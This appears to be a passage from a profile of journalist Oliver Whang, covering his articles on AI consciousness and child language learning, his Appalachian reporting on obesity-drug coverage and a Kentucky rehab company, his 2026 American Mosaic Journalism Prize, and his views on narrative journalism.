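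The method has since gained supporters and critics. Butlin, Long and 18 co-authors developed it further in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, printed in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026. As cited in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026), the co-authors include Lindsay and David Chalmers, the philosopher whose "hard problem" Whang had used to express his doubt. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) extends the checklist to theories that reject computational functionalism, and *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) uses it to propose protections for AI systems. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) accepts the indicators as evidence but argues that a system could have many of them without there being any subject to have the experiences. Experts still disagree, and the 2023 verdict applies only to the designs examined at the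 time.

### What Whang's ending commits him to

Whang ends the article by discussing other animals. He compares research on their experience to shooting arrows from moving platforms at targets that change shape, though he grants that "sometimes we get a hit". He then lists the ways people investigate other minds, from talking to dissection, and writes that "we still don't know what makes us conscious", before closing with the sentence "We just know that we are."

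This is the closest he comes in these articles to giving his own view of consciousness, and it is a modest one. Most of the people he interviewed could accept that the cause is unknown. In the last sentence he commits himself to slightly more, because some philosophers, known as illusionists, hold that consciousness does not exist or that people are badly mistaken about what it is like. Neither sentence is about machines. If nobody knows what makes humans conscious, it is hard to be sure whether a machine could be, so the ending is not evidence that Whang rejects AI consciousness.

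### Smaller models and a toddler's camera

Two other articles are about what language models can reveal about human learning. Whang's *The Race to Make AI Smaller, Smarter* (30 May 2023) covers the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train a good language model on roughly 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old has encountered. DT Next's reprint, *The race to make AI smaller, and smarter*, contrasts this with the trillion words used to train DeepMind's Chinchilla. The organisers wanted models that researchers could build without a large company's computers. They also hoped to test nativism, the theory associated with Noam Chomsky that humans are born with an understanding of how language works. A model that lacked this understanding but learned language from about as many words as a child encounters would be evidence against the theory, although Whang noted that it would still lack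 a child's body and social life.

The later article, "From Baby Talk to Baby A.I.," dates from 30 April 2024, and The Star reprinted it as *From baby talk to baby artificial intelligence* (2024). Brenden Lake, a psychologist at New York University, had spent an hour a week for 11 months recording from a camera on his one-year-old daughter's hat, hoping to train a model on what she saw and heard. His team had already trained a model on 60 hours of older footage from a boy's camera, and it could match words such as "sand" and "car" to the right moments. This suggests that children might learn some words mainly by association. Linda Smith, a psychologist at Indiana University, objected that children choose what to attend to, while "These models just predict." Lake had still not trained the model on his daughter's recordings when Spike (2025) profiled him in *Professor Brenden Lake Zeroes In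 Where Machine and Human Intelligence Meet*.

The Star's copy of the article attributes Llama 3 to Google, though Meta made it. It also says that an average five-year-old has been exposed to about 300,000 words, which is hard to reconcile with the BabyLM figure of 100 million words by age 13. At a steady rate, a child would have heard nearly 40 million by five.

Whang is more outspoken here than in 2023. He calls recent claims of consciousness and general intelligence from industry labs "dubious", and describes how Claude 3, a model from the AI company Anthropic, flagged a sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents as a suspected test. He writes that such reports "often smell like marketing ploys". He offers no evidence about the companies' motives, and a model can correctly detect a test whether or not it is conscious. He is criticizing how companies present their products,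 so the remark is compatible with the question he left open in September. The article seems to be his latest on AI.

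## Reporting on addiction and health, a prize and a return to philosophy, 2024 to 2026

### From the Science desk to freelance work

Whang kept writing for the Times after his fellowship, which probably ended in mid-2023. In 2024 he published three long pieces on health, poverty and addiction in Appalachia, the mountain region that includes West Virginia and eastern Kentucky. He was almost certainly working on his article about a Kentucky rehabilitation company while he was still writing about AI, since it came out in December 2024 and the judges of his 2026 prize called the work "years-long".

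He had also written about work and money before the fellowship. His article "Hating Your Job Is Cool. But Is It a Labor Movement?", which The New York Times Magazine published on 15 February 2022, is about the Reddit forum r/antiwork. The forum began in 2013 as a place for anarchists to discuss abolishing work. During the pandemic it filled with posts about bad bosses, low pay and quitting, and it grew from 13,000 subscribers in 2019 to more than 1.7 million in January 2022. One popular post urged members to turn a strike at McDonald's into a larger one for pay of $25 an hour. People printed out the post author's boycott sign and taped it up in restaurants.

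On 25 January 2022, Doreen Ford, one of the forum's volunteer moderators, gave an interview to Fox News. Members hated it and asked what right she had to speak for them. The moderators briefly closed the forum to outsiders, and a rival forum, r/workreform, gained more than 400,000 members within a day. Whang described theories going around that "some outside corporate mastermind" controlled the moderators. He also interviewed Ford, who had received graphic threats and insults about her appearance. "I had good intentions, but, yeah, that only does so much," she told him.

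Whang reported that posts about abusive bosses dominated the forum again within days. Alan Medlar and colleagues at the University of Helsinki later counted the posts and comments, and found that activity fell sharply after the interview even as the number of subscribers kept rising. The number of subscribers is therefore weak evidence on the question in Whang's title.

The Heising-Simons Foundation is very likely referring to this work when it says he has written about "online labor movements". The foundation also credits him with writing about cockfighting in Oklahoma and with work for The New Yorker. It gives no titles or dates for these, and does not say whether the cockfighting article appeared in The New Yorker.

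### Obesity drugs in West Virginia

The foundation's page on Whang lists three selected works, dated between June and December 2024. The first, *In States That Won't Pay for Obesity Drugs*, came out in The New York Times on 25 June. It opens with Joanna Bailey, a family doctor and obesity specialist with a small clinic in Wyoming County, West Virginia. She estimated that about a quarter of the people she saw would benefit from GLP-1s, appetite-reducing drugs such as Wegovy and Zepbound. Some of her patients had lost 15 to 20 percent of their weight on them. Most people in the area had no insurance that covered the drugs, and the full price was $1,000 to $1,400 a month, which Bailey said even her richest patients couldn't afford.

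Whang explains why so many people had no insurance cover for obesity drugs. Some private insurers helped to pay for them. Most state programmes under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, paid for them only to manage diabetes. Medicare, which mainly insures older people, covered Wegovy and Zepbound only for patients with heart problems. The West Virginia state agency that insures more than 75,000 teachers, municipal workers and other public employees, along with their families, ran a pilot programme that paid for the drugs, but cancelled it in March 2024. The pilot had 1,000 participants, according to News From The States, a news site that covers state governments. The Times reported that those who took the drugs had lost weight and were healthier, and that some were despondent about losing access to them.

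The argument against paying for weight-loss drugs is their cost. North Carolina spent $100 million on them for public employees in 2023, a tenth of all its spending on prescriptions, and announced in January 2024 that it would stop. Connecticut was on course to spend more than $35 million in 2024 on a limited programme. West Virginia had the highest rate of obesity in the country, at 41 percent. If that share of 75,000 employees took the drugs at $1,000 a month, they would cost nearly $370 million a year. The real figure would be much lower, because insurers negotiate discounts and many people would not want the drugs. Still, state officials could accept that their pilot had worked and fear what would happen if everyone eligible joined.

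The headline, "They May as Well Have Never Been Created", favors the patients' side. But Whang puts the figures from North Carolina and Connecticut near the top, so readers learn about the states' difficulty soon after Bailey's. He attributes Bailey's estimate to her and then checks how widely people share her view, much as he did with the bird medics of New Delhi. When she says that medicine has separated "the haves and the have-nots", he adds that many doctors in West Virginia say the same.

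Things did not improve much for people like Bailey's patients over the following year. In April 2025 the Trump administration dropped a proposal that would have made state Medicaid programmes pay for some of these drugs as obesity treatments. It later agreed with the makers of Wegovy and Zepbound on lower prices for Medicaid, Medicare and people who buy the drugs directly. News From The States described the deals' effect on states' costs as unclear and did not mention insurance plans for state employees, the group in Whang's article.

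### Lynch and Louisa

In *Two Appalachias* (2024), Whang moved on to eastern Kentucky. The London Review of Books published the piece on 1 August as its Diary, a regular slot for personal essays. It begins with the United States Coal and Coke Company, which set up a mining camp in 1917 at the foot of Black Mountain, the highest peak in Kentucky, and named it after the company's president, Thomas Lynch. By the start of the Second World War, more than 10,000 people lived in Lynch and the mines employed 4,000.

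*Opioids Ravaged a Kentucky Town. Then Rehab Became Its Business* (Whang, 2024), the third and best-known of the selected works, also describes a town dominated by a single employer. Published on 11 December 2024, it is about Louisa, a small town whose largest company was Addiction Recovery Care (ARC). Unlike Lynch, which was founded as a company town, Louisa already had residents with a long attachment to the place when ARC grew up around addiction treatment. According to the Times's summary, "an unbearable social crisis" had become the town's main source of economic opportunity.

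ARC treated people for addiction and trained them for jobs, some of them in the company itself. Longreads (2024), a site that recommends long articles, noted that many people in Louisa had not welcomed its success. In the passage that Longreads reprinted, Whang calls the company and the town a ball of "altruistic idealism, entrepreneurial ambition and small-town drama". He argues that nobody can properly judge ARC's financial benefits without considering the stigma of addiction, the politics of religion and lifelong residents' feelings for their home. This is a sensible way to approach the town's resentment, because someone could be glad of the jobs and believe in the treatment but still feel that the town was no longer theirs. It also makes the article hard to reduce to a verdict for or against the company.

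One of the people Whang follows is Ingrid Jackson, who was from Louisville, Kentucky's largest city, and had never lived in a small town or a trailer before. The Sunday Read (2025), a Times podcast that carried the article on 19 January, introduces the article with her history. When she was a year old, her father, who had schizophrenia, killed a 76-year-old woman. In 2010, at 27, Jackson was in a car accident, and a doctor prescribed her pain pills. Not long afterwards, she was using heroin. Over the next decade she went through rehabilitation nine times and relapsed each time. Her most recent attempt came in 2022, after a court sentenced her son to life in prison for murder.

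Those nine relapses matter to the argument as well as to the portrait. The town's economy depends on treating an illness that often comes back, so the same person may need the company's services many times. That does not mean the company wants people to relapse, but it makes the number of patients a poor measure of how much good the treatment does. The details about Jackson's father and son are harder to justify as part of this argument. They show how much she had been through before she reached Louisa, but they are also the most shocking facts available, and they come first.

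Longreads praised Whang for writing about the town and its people with "nuance and humanity". The prize judges described the subject more harshly. They said it showed what happens when a rehabilitation company "essentially takes over a community", and called the picture "devastating". The passage in Longreads is less one-sided because it includes idealism among the company's motives and small-town drama among the town's problems.

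ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and the Lexington Herald-Leader, a Kentucky newspaper, later examined ARC's finances more closely in a joint investigation. One former employee, who had led recovery groups at ARC, alleged that a supervisor told him to bill for a day of cancelled sessions and make up a group discussion, including quotations from clients. He said he refused but often saw others do it. The two newsrooms also reported that Kentucky paid so well for drug treatment that companies bused in clients from other states.

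If that is right, Louisa's prosperity depended on decisions about public money that its residents did not control. Whang's central question is how a company and a town change each other. Whether the company billed honestly is a separate question, but the allegations are relevant to his because a cut in the state's payments or a fraud case could leave the town without its largest employer.

### The American Mosaic Journalism Prize

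On 8 February 2026, the Heising-Simons Foundation announced that Whang had won that year's American Mosaic Journalism Prize (*Two Freelance Journalists Awarded $100,000 Each for Elevating Stories of Underrepresented Communities*, 2026). The other winner was Kavitha Cardoza, a reporter in Washington, D.C., who covers children, education and poverty. Each received $100,000, which the foundation calls one of the largest sums for a journalism prize in the United States.

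The prize goes to freelancers for long-form, narrative or deep reporting on groups in the United States that the media overlook or stereotype. It covers print, audio and photography, but not books, films or self-published work. Whang's articles on AI and consciousness fall outside the prize's subject, and none of his three selected works is about AI.

Journalists cannot apply for the prize themselves. The Heising-Simons Foundation asks hundreds of editors, reporters, academics and others in the field to nominate candidates in confidence, and the winners learn that they were considered only when they are told they have won. A group of established journalists scores the eligible entries. The highest-scoring candidates go to a panel of ten judges, who do not know who nominated whom and who meet in person to agree on two winners. The judges also give considerable weight to the work a candidate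 may do in future. The 2026 panel included Katherine Boo, an independent writer, Vann R. Newkirk II, a senior editor at The Atlantic, and Dara T. Mathis, a freelancer who had won the prize in 2024.

Winners can spend the money however they like and have no obligations to the foundation, which says this helps protect their freedom as journalists. The foundation limits the prize to freelancers because they often work with little money and have to be their own business manager, accountant and lawyer. But it says they are also free to spend a long time on one subject. Whang, for example, spent years on his work on Louisa.

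In their citation, the judges praised his portrayal of "people experiencing poverty, racism, and addiction" in parts of the country that reporters rarely cover in depth. They singled out only the Louisa article and credited him with "a rare talent".

### His statement on journalism

The announcement includes a short statement by Whang about his work. It is the fullest account of his views on journalism in the foundation's material, and he does not mention AI in it.

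He says that many people, himself included, make sense of the world through narrative, but that "narratives can be distorting". He explains that people are not just characters in a story or examples that help a writer make a point. He calls this a central tension in his work and career so far. He also worries that being a journalist "can sometimes feel voyeuristic, and difficult to justify".

These are different problems, because a reporter could describe someone accurately and still be a voyeur, looking at suffering without doing anything about it, while a reporter with good motives could distort a life by choosing only the parts that fit the story. Jackson's history raises both. No one has shown it to be inaccurate, but it puts the worst events of her life in front of strangers and serves to introduce an article about a company and a town. Bailey is in a similar but milder position, since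 she appears partly to make a dispute about state budgets easier to follow.

Whang says he would "like to think" his reporting builds a record of what happened, which people can look at and feel something about. This mainly answers the charge of voyeurism, because it gives the looking a purpose. It is a weaker answer to the charge of distortion, because someone has to decide what goes into a record, and a magazine writer orders the facts to hold a reader's attention. He does not claim to have solved this problem. The setting was also somewhat ironic, since he was accepting a prize that rewards narrative reporting.

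He then says that some parts of the record can come from people directly, but that his role is "to be an outside observer, or witness". He claims only that the outsider's view is different and important to have, not that it is better than the residents' own. That claim holds up even though outsiders have often misdescribed Appalachia, and Whang grew up in New Jersey and lives in Boston. In a town as divided as Louisa, someone who neither works for the company nor resents it may also find it easier to listen to both sides. But an outsider still depends on what people choose to tell him, and can miss things that any resident would know.

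### MIT and a novel

By the time of the prize, Whang was a doctoral student in philosophy at MIT. The foundation does not say when he started or which area of philosophy he is studying. Philosophy of mind would be a natural guess, given his articles on consciousness.

He was also writing a novel, which the London Review of Books mentions in its one-line note on him. The foundation still described it as a work in progress in February 2026. Neither gives its title or subject.
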